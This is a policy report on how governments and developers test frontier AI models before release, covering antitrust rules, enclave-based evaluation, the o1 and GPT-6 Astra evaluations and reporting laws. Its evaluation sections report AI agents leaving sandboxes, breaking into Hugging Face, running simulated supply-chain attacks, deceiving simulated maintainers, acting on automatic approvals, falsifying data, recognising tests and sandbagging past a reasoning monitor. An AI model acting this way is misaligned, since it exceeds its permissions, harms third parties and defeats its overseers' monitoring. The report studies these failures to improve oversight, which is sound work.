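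Uncertainty about what developers can lawfully share also affects security, including efforts to detect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale without permission. Each developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so they could detect more by sharing information. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing such information through the Forum, but were unsure how much the law allowed. Meserole said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

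On 23 July 2026, four members of Congress introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would exempt two kinds of cooperation between companies from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance on six kinds of serious AI risk, including theft by certain foreign states, weapons development and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first told the Justice Department about the risk and their plan.

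Several conditions are meant to prevent abuse. Companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve any other purpose. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If someone sues, the company must prove that it qualifies. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

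The bill expressly states that its exemption for exchanging information does not allow price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. It includes no such statement for joint delays. A delay can reduce a risk and also give slower companies time to catch up with a competitor, so courts would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to distinguish delays meant for safety from those meant to limit competition.

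Notices of planned joint delays would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the Justice Department could use them only when seeking an injunction under the act. The companies would not get immunity, since the department could use a notice to stop the plan it described. These protections would apply only to notices sent to the Justice Department about joint delays, so they would not cover test results that a developer gave CAISI.

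Officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for large companies to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a specific concern. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share Ferguson's worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to add one to defense legislation. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether joint slowdowns needed special protection.

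The officials have a good case where companies exchange technical details of threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and they could say the same about jailbreaks. The case is harder to make for joint delays, because the 2014 statement did not cover agreements about output. Little of this applies to a single developer that briefs a government on its own model, because it is not making an agreement with a competitor. The problem arises again if several developers want to offer the government more than the 30 days in the June order. An article in Just Security argues that each might fear falling behind if it did so alone, yet could break the law by arranging it with the others. The article was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, so they have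 an interest in the matter.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Legal terms work only if people comply with them. Privacy-preserving evaluation reduces that dependence by running the test where neither side can see the other's material. On 27 March 2026 CAISI agreed to study such methods with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, a free software library for this purpose. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions trade secrets, data protection and national security as reasons for confidentiality. The notice describes planned research and reports no results. Its examples of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity.

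The method that OpenMined has developed with other partners relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer chip. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer sees only scrambled data. It can also issue a signed fingerprint of the software running inside. A user can compare this with the fingerprint of the software that is supposed to be running. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

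1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and its own code.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud provider and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside.
3. Each party asks for the signed fingerprint and checks the software for itself.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange a fake model and fake questions to practice with.
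5. Both upload their real material. Either can hide parts of its code, and a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
6. Each reviews what it can see of the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

UK AISI and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and a public set of biology questions, so neither had a real secret at stake. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) report that the evaluation took less than two hours after setup. Anthropic could read UK AISI's code but not the questions.

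The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model with private weights. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons, some of which concerned weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested it, using its own questions about harmful content, but CAISI did not take part. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

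The parties still had to trust the chip manufacturer to protect its keys, and to trust the enclave's lowest-level software, which outsiders cannot inspect. They also had to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud provider would not conspire against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. The evaluators therefore relied partly on the company whose model they were testing to confirm that the protection was working.

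Another gap was that some of Google's code went uninspected. The method is supposed to let each party confirm that the other's hidden code cannot leak anything, but Google could not easily rewrite its model to use only public software, and AVERI accepted this. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all of these weaknesses. A government with classified questions would probably want an independent cloud provider and an independent check of the fingerprint before relying on the system.

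An enclave also does not prove that the model inside is the one customers will get, though Beers and Toner list protection against swapping models as a possible future feature. Size is another obstacle, because the pilot used a single graphics chip and the largest models need many connected machines. The pilot's question-and-answer format is also much simpler than UK AISI's cyber ranges, and Trask and colleagues only speculate about using the method for cyber evaluations.

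Keeping the test secret can also make it less useful to the developer. If only the evaluator sees the answers, the developer learns its score but not which requests got past the safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues note that after an earlier outside evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. One compromise is to keep most of the questions secret for future tests and give the developer a few examples of each serious failure.

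### Candor and accountability

Companies justify legal protection mainly by arguing that they will share more if sharing cannot hurt them. Cybersecurity offers some support for this. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because of legal advice, and in 2015 Congress passed a statutory exemption. Just Security credits that law with making the rules much clearer, but gives no figures on whether companies shared more afterwards. The cybersecurity record is therefore better evidence that legal fear discourages sharing than that an exemption increases it.

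The objection is that secrecy also protects companies from people with good reason to hold them to account. Copyright is the clearest example, since information about training data that an evaluator needs might also help an author prove a claim. Under the White House framework, neither the developer nor the government has to publish results, so customers might also never learn that a company released a model despite a serious warning.

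Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy of government AI reviews. The column accepts that secret tests would not inspire confidence in drugs or cars, but argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. On this view, the reviews mainly give the government early knowledge of new capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This argument supports withholding what a model can do to a power grid more strongly than withholding whether the developer fixed the problem before release.

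Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer cite privacy, security and trade secrets as conclusive reasons for refusing outside scrutiny, because technology can protect all three. When they wrote this in 2025, the technology had been tried on a language model only once, using public material, so the claim was premature, and the 2026 pilot supports it only for a fairly simple test. They make a stronger point about companies' power over researchers. In OpenMined's early projects, the company being studied could reject any research question, so they want laws requiring companies to accept important research.

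Lawmakers can protect a disclosure without protecting the conduct it reveals. For example, an agency could promise not to use a voluntary briefing as evidence but keep its power to investigate and demand the same documents by law. This would not reassure every company, because the briefing might prompt an investigation. But greater candor would not justify full immunity, which would let a developer avoid penalties by confessing early.

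A jailbreak is most dangerous before the developer fixes it, so an agreement could also allow publication after the repair, unless the same method works on other models. Information that stays hazardous for longer, such as weapons knowledge, could be kept from the public but shared with some people outside the agency. De Mooy mentions a bill that would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. If a similar duty applied to test results, elected officials could ask why a release went ahead, and the test itself would not have to be published.

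## Giving government evaluators access to a model before release

After a developer and a government testing body agree on terms, the evaluators usually have a few days or weeks with an unfamiliar model. In that time they have to get it working with their own software, complete hundreds of test runs, work out why it succeeded or failed, and warn the developer about any serious problems before launch.

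### From scoping to the final report

The developer and the evaluators first agree on which risks the evaluators will test for and, if the model acts on its own, which systems it may touch. Setting those limits on systems went wrong in the UK AISI incident of July 2026. AISI later explained that it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents went out of bounds in ten runs, and quotes UK AISI's admission that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior.

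The developer then supplies a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from a particular point in training. Evaluators usually query it on the developer's servers. To test an agent, they also need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's commands run.

The American and British institutes used sandboxes in late 2024 to test o1, an OpenAI model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps. It then turned the model's reply into a command, ran it in the sandbox and put the output into the next message. This loop continued until the model finished the task or used up its allowance of steps.

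A sandbox protects outsiders only if its connections are secure. IT Brief UK reported that after the July incident, UK AISI began restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can flag or stop a forbidden action as it happens. It also began reviewing its tests so that containment would not depend on a model's own restraint. Mathur quotes the institute as saying it ran its later Zero Energy tests with internet access turned off.

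Much of the work in a test goes into making sure that a failure reflects the model and not a fault in the test. With o1, staff first ran the tests on a set of practice tasks and checked the results for technical faults that could hide the model's abilities. They corrected the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks, made more corrections and reran everything before writing their report. Using separate practice tasks let them fix the software without tailoring it to the questions used for the final results.

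The evaluators then give the developer their preliminary findings. The developer can point out errors, explain which safeguards the test left out and start fixing problems. US AISI and UK AISI briefed OpenAI before it released o1 on 5 December 2024, but did not publish their report until 18 December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published with the model, mentions the government tests but not their results, so a business deciding on release day whether to use o1 could not have learned what the two governments had found.

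OpenAI handled this better in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day the model was released and included UK AISI's main findings and their limitations. UK AISI published its own account of the most worrying test on 28 September, 25 days later. Some findings stay private, however. For example, UK AISI never published its biological results with the o1 report, although US AISI published its own.

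### What each level of access can show

Evaluators can learn different things depending on how much of the system the developer opens to them.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Use the model as a customer would | How well do the model and its safeguards work together? |
| Reduced-safeguard version | Get answers that the product would block | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
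| Visible reasoning | Read the text that the model produces before it answers or acts | Why did the model act as it did, and had it recognized the test? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Could more training bring out hidden abilities or remove safeguards? |
| Internal documents | Study the developer's analysis of threats and safeguards | Did the developer test for the right dangers? |

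SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. The model refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless requests, down from 99 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grey-box access is a middle level. OpenAI let four private red-teaming companies attack Astra through a special connection that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that the companies could probe weak points far more systematically than an ordinary customer could, and that they found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. This is better evidence than the same result from testers without that information, though OpenAI set the criteria and reported the outcome.

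Reading a model's reasoning helps evaluators tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate breach of the rules. If a model asks for permission, receives an automatic reply and goes ahead, its reasoning sometimes shows whether it mistook the reply for a person's approval, which a record of its actions alone cannot show.

Evaluators can't treat a model's written reasoning as a complete record of its thinking. When UK AISI instructed Astra to control what appeared in its reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain content, the model complied in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing down any reasoning. Astra solved problems with a time rating of 30.9 minutes 50 percent of the time, compared with a rating of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems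 in training. A model that can do more without written reasoning leaves evaluators less to read. UK AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

Fine-tuning a model can reveal what ordinary questioning misses. OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound because better prompts or fine-tuning might reveal more capability. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on a safeguard for open-weight protein models, in which developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked but would not necessarily remain effective after fine-tuning, a weakness that an evaluator who could only question the models would have missed. For a closed model, the result of a fine-tuning test matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or someone steals the weights.

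Internal documents let evaluators look for dangers that nobody tested and that test scores therefore don't cover. OpenAI wrote a confidential report on Astra's safeguards, which its leaders used when they approved the launch. The public summary omits details that could help attackers. OpenAI also shared its detailed biological threat scenarios with a few trusted outsiders, who could comment on whether it had chosen the right ones.

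### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. Their report on o1 a month later included scores for both o1 and the upgraded Sonnet, which was one of several models used for comparison.

The institutes tested o1 on hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They ran separate tests but worked together on methods and interpretation. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they used question-and-answer exams, tasks for agents, and sessions in which a scientist examined the model as it worked. The table compares o1 with the best earlier model on each test.

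| Test | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks for an apprentice in cybersecurity | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models, on a scale from no improvement to the human best | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

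In the hacking tests, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded in any of ten attempts. US AISI allowed up to 100 messages per attempt. The joint report's introduction gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46 percent, but its detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36 percent.

OpenAI's new model, o1, was therefore ahead in only one row. Its lead of ten percentage points was small, amounting to four of 40 challenges, and each score had a standard error of about eight points. All three challenges that only o1 solved involved cryptography. In biology, without extra tools, o1 scored below human experts on every set of questions except one about reading data tables in research papers. Access to bioinformatics software improved its results, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. NIST concluded that o1 largely matched the earlier models apart from its additional cryptography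 skills.

The evaluators had good reason to think they had underestimated the model's abilities. The early version they tested often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output, so they had to add ways for it to recover. It also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. The evaluators spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and UK AISI tried only one design for the software that ran its hacking agent. Most of UK AISI's hacking tasks were at the two easiest levels, only two required an expert, and none required the skills of a hostile state. US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether any system was safe or ready for release.

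Experts elsewhere in government helped interpret the scores. Specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA read the records of the American hacking runs and commented on how difficult and realistic the challenges were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. CAISI now gets such advice through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The advice is most useful when a score is ambiguous. For example, someone who follows real hacking groups can judge whether the ability to solve three more cryptography puzzles would help one of them.

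### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

The 2024 tests measured what a model could do when instructed, and by 2026 UK AISI was also testing what a model would do when nobody had asked for anything harmful. It based one new test on recent cases in which AI agents had carried out supply-chain attacks on real software projects. A supply-chain attack tampers with software in order to reach the systems of people who rely on it.

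UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous cyber activity, switched off. The test simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models made up the response to every command, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

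GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a simulated target outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks included attempts to deceive the simulated people who maintained the software.

OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 samples (12 percent). UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the later figure may come from a different set of runs. The card also reports that attacks fell to 2 in 500 when UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds. Spelling out the limits of such a task can therefore prevent most of this behavior, but evaluators cannot rely on it to prevent all of it.

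OpenAI reports that Astra asked for permission before acting in 81 percent of cases. It received automatic replies telling it to use its best judgment, and in 27 percent of cases it went ahead after receiving only these replies. In some of those cases, it had identified the reply as automatic in its reasoning. The two older models never asked for permission.

The simulation makes these results harder to interpret. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behavior on real networks. In earlier incidents, however, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their limits. UK AISI therefore thought Astra might attempt the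 same kind of attack outside a simulation.

The test shows that the underlying model sometimes exceeds its instructions, but the 29.2 percent figure does not measure how often the released product would attack someone. Customers get the model with its classifiers on, and few will give it a hacking task with a history of failure and an apparently forgotten internet connection. OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads the released model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. Customers depend on the classifiers and monitor to contain the underlying model's behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss misconduct and that a harmful action can take place before it intervenes.

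OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, had found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Both findings can be right, since a model may behave well in the situations its developer thought of and badly in one an outsider invented. This is a strong argument for outside testing, although UK AISI's test also covered only a narrow range of misconduct. In a separate test, the institute found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to. It concluded that past incidents are a useful guide for designing tests, but that nobody yet knows how to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

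### How a test can mislead

Evaluators' most common complaint is lack of time. Apollo Research, a private organization that tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo declined to treat low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often showed that it had recognized that it was being tested. UK AISI also ran short of time. It completed four simple tests related to monitoring Astra's reasoning, but none in which the model worked as an agent, where a monitoring failure would do the most harm.

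A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found signs of recognition in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples and 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's. Astra's rate was 50.6 percent at the highest setting. Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic, but removing every clue is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

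The worst case would be sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the affected answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret. Because Astra was following instructions, the test is weak evidence of whether it would sandbag unprompted.

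Evaluators can also underestimate a model through weak elicitation, which means failing to bring out what it can do. US AISI found a small example in the o1 tests. The older models leveled off as they used more messages, while o1 kept solving more challenges, so its score depended partly on the decision to stop at 100 messages. UK AISI has since published studies showing that larger computing budgets change both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. A low score from a test that used little computing may only mean that the evaluators stopped too soon.

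Scores can also be too high. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one study broke the rules in some hacking tests. The rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. A program that checks only for the right answer may count a forbidden shortcut as a success, so evaluators also have to examine how the model reached the answer. They can't read everything when there are hundreds of runs that each last for hours. UK AISI has released tools, including Inspect Scout and Transect, to help them find the passages that need a closer look.

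Tests also stop being useful as models improve. UK AISI had expected to use the Zero Energy range for several months, but GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it almost at once, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Once a model succeeds in every run, evaluators can't use the test to tell whether the next model is better. The institute plans a harder version with stronger barriers inside the network and a choice of starting points inside and outside it.

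The tested checkpoint may differ from the model that customers receive. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the public can use the model in the same way, but it is not evidence that the stricter safeguards work. A reassuring result from an early checkpoint can also make the released model seem safer than it is. Evaluators could guard against both mistakes by repeating a small part of the test on the release version.

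### How deep the access should go

Evaluators mostly argue for deeper access by listing what they could not find out. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they could have reached clearer conclusions with more time, larger budgets and more agent designs, and by observing the model in realistic use. Two years later, Apollo had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of GPT-5.5, because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

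When UK AISI used the ordinary interface, up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking runs. The institute intends to use such summaries to monitor models during its own hacking tests. If they are missing, it knows less about the model and has less warning that a test is getting out of control.

Developers have serious reasons to limit evaluators' access. It could expose trade secrets, and a model's full reasoning would be valuable for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Wider access also raises the risk of an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's own tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened control over who could use them. From OpenAI's point of view, containment could fail at any outside team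 that has a version with reduced safeguards, and UK AISI's incident that month showed that this includes government teams.

Security is a weaker reason to refuse evaluators access altogether. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI, and Help Net Security reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organizations during Anthropic's own tests. Limiting testing to the developer does not necessarily make a model safer. These incidents support strict containment by everyone who handles such a model, including its developer.

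OpenAI's own methods also support the evaluators' case for access. Much of its internal red-teaming used Astra's reasoning and the company's confidential safeguard policies, which outsiders can't get through ordinary interfaces. OpenAI writes that this gave its staff a significant advantage in finding weaknesses, so outside teams without this information will presumably miss some.

The risk depends on the kind of access. Evaluators can read a model's reasoning through a controlled connection without receiving the weights, as Apollo did for two days, and there seems to be little reason to give a trusted government team less. Fine-tuning is more dangerous because it can produce a version of the model with no safeguards. The developer could reduce that danger by running the training on its own servers with examples the evaluator supplies, then deleting the resulting model. Officials could read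 the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises without taking copies.

Giving evaluators more time may burden a developer more than any of these, since each extra week can delay a product while competitors release theirs. Developers can provide some of that time before the final test by giving evaluators an earlier checkpoint to set up their software. Evaluators can then fix the kind of tool-calling faults that slowed the o1 test, and use their days with the near-final model for testing.

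## Reporting the developer's own test results

Government evaluators can test only part of an unreleased model in the time they have. For the rest, officials depend on tests that the developer ran itself, over a longer period and with much better access. They can rarely repeat these tests, so they have to judge the results from the developer's description.

### What an official needs to know

If a developer reports only that its model scored 60 percent on a virology exam, an official has almost nothing to act on. The model may have answered textbook questions that any biology student could answer, or practical ones that most specialists get wrong. The developer may have tested an early version, asked each question only once, or left on a filter that blocked the most dangerous answers. A usable report covers eight points.

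| Point | What the developer should state | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might cause harm, how the model would help and what stops them now | Relying on a test that has little to do with the danger |
| Model version | Which checkpoint it tested and how that differs from the release | Applying an early result to the finished product |
| Task set | How many tasks, how hard, and whether the model may have seen them in training | Taking memory or easy questions for skill |
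| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, computing budget and staff time | Taking a weak effort for a weak model |
| Runs | Attempts per task and the rule for counting a success | Taking one lucky run for a reliable ability |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error and any known faults in the test | Taking chance for a change in the model |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on and which were off | Confusing the model's capability with the product's |
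| Decision | What the developer did because of the result | Assuming that a bad result had consequences |

The other details of a test matter only if the test is relevant to the threat. If the main obstacle for an amateur who wants to make a pathogen is a lack of laboratory skill, even a carefully run written exam on viruses provides little evidence about whether the model removes that obstacle.

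When developers report test results, they are most likely to leave out what they decided based on them. If a company sets a limit before testing and commits to a response if the limit is crossed, an official can check whether it kept to both. If it interprets the score only afterwards, it can always find a reason to call the score acceptable. The official also needs to know what else the company's leaders considered, such as OpenAI's confidential report on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards.

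### Three runs in ten

One of UK AISI's cyber ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a network. In 2026, a model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint later did so in 6 of 10. A public body ran this test, but developers' own hacking tests produce the same kind of results.

A developer could truthfully write that either checkpoint "completed the range", but this would be just as true of a model that succeeded once in a hundred attempts as of one that never failed. The phrase also omits the computing budget, the safeguards and whether anyone was defending the network.

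Even the counts give only a rough estimate of each checkpoint's underlying success rate. The exact 95 percent confidence interval, which covers the rates reasonably compatible with a result, runs from about 7 to 65 percent for the first checkpoint and from about 26 to 88 percent for the second, so the intervals overlap a great deal.

Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would split those nine successes 6 to 3, or more unevenly, about 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5 percent before they call a difference established. The two counts alone therefore do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better, although it may well be.

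More runs would help. If the proportions stayed the same over 30 runs each, with 9 and 18 successes, the figure would fall to about 4 percent. The 40 extra runs would cost about $17,000 at $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run on the Zero Energy range. That is little for a frontier developer. A cheaper improvement is to report how many of the 32 steps the model completed in each run, because a model that usually stops at step 30 is much more capable than one that usually stops at step 5.

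The right conclusion also depends on what the official is deciding. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals may not care which checkpoint is better. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 7 percent chance, the attacker still succeeds at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed attack may alert the defenders, but three successes in ten are already enough to justify a warning.

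Failures are even easier to misread. If a model fails in all ten runs, its underlying success rate could still be as high as 31 percent. A developer that reports "the model cannot complete the range" after such a result is claiming much more than it has shown. These margins also cover only chance variation between runs on one simulated network, so the uncertainty about real networks is larger.

### System cards, risk reports and the reporting tiers

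Developers already publish many of their results in system cards. But a government official who first reads a card on release day can no longer influence the launch, and because the card is public, the developer has to leave out anything that would help an attacker.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which became a central part of its safety policy when the company rewrote it in February 2026. A system card mainly presents test results for one model. In a risk report, the company explains how much danger it thinks remains and why, based on the threats, test results and safeguards. This is closer to what an official has to decide, and it makes the company's reasoning easier to challenge. But the company still chooses the evidence and makes the judgment, so an official also needs the underlying results.

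Biology is the field where it is hardest to decide who should see the details. The industry's proposal is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which dates from March 2025. It divides the contents of a report among three audiences:

- The public should get the research question, the general method, the models tested, an example task, the main findings and the study's limitations. If people took part, the report should describe their expertise.
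- Trusted networks, which include relevant government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, should also get the full threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and the techniques used to improve the model's performance.
- Only those who need to act should get specific vulnerabilities, the biological training data and private test sets. They include the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies.

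The tiers are defaults, and the developer can limit information to a smaller audience if a result is alarming. For example, a report would normally name the model, but not if the model had an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. The developer could share the flaw more widely after repairing it or after a fixed period, such as 12 months.

Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because a detailed account of a test the model failed gives an attacker little help, and outsiders need the details to judge whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit the ability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the public may need to know only the overall level of risk.

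The tiers are useful to an official mainly as a list of what to ask for. The public tier omits most of the information about elicitation. Many experts wanted this information published, but there was no consensus. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing at least an estimate of the elicitation effort, such as the hours spent. Its list does not include the decision that the results informed. The Forum also recommends keeping full scenarios for the gravest threats mostly private even within trusted networks, although a government would need those most. The Forum called the tiers preliminary, but its publications list of September 2026 shows no revision.

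### What the law requires

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained models above a computing threshold to report to the federal government on their training, their security and their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Now only the European Union and three U.S. states impose reporting duties.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and document serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the European market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. Under the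 code, the company must also give its reasons for going ahead, which the American laws do not expressly require. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies must repeat the risk assessment before a significant update.

The three state laws use nearly the same wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the reporting requirement.

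| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document about a model | Model Report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report with machine-readable summaries |
| Recipient | AI Office | Public | Public | Public |
| Deadline | Before entering the EU market | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment |
| Sent to the authority in confidence | Full Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use |
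| Responsible authority | European Commission, through the AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
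| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audit from January 2028 |

The summaries contain much less than the eight points an official needs. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, does not require developers to state the number of runs, the margin of error, the computing budget or the checkpoint tested. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gaps. A developer could probably satisfy either law with a few sentences on each risk.

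The definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what the reports must cover. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A model that helps a human hacker who directs each step can be very dangerous without meeting the cyberattack part of this definition. A model's strong result on a cyber range may therefore matter a great deal to the NSA without having to appear in a transparency report.

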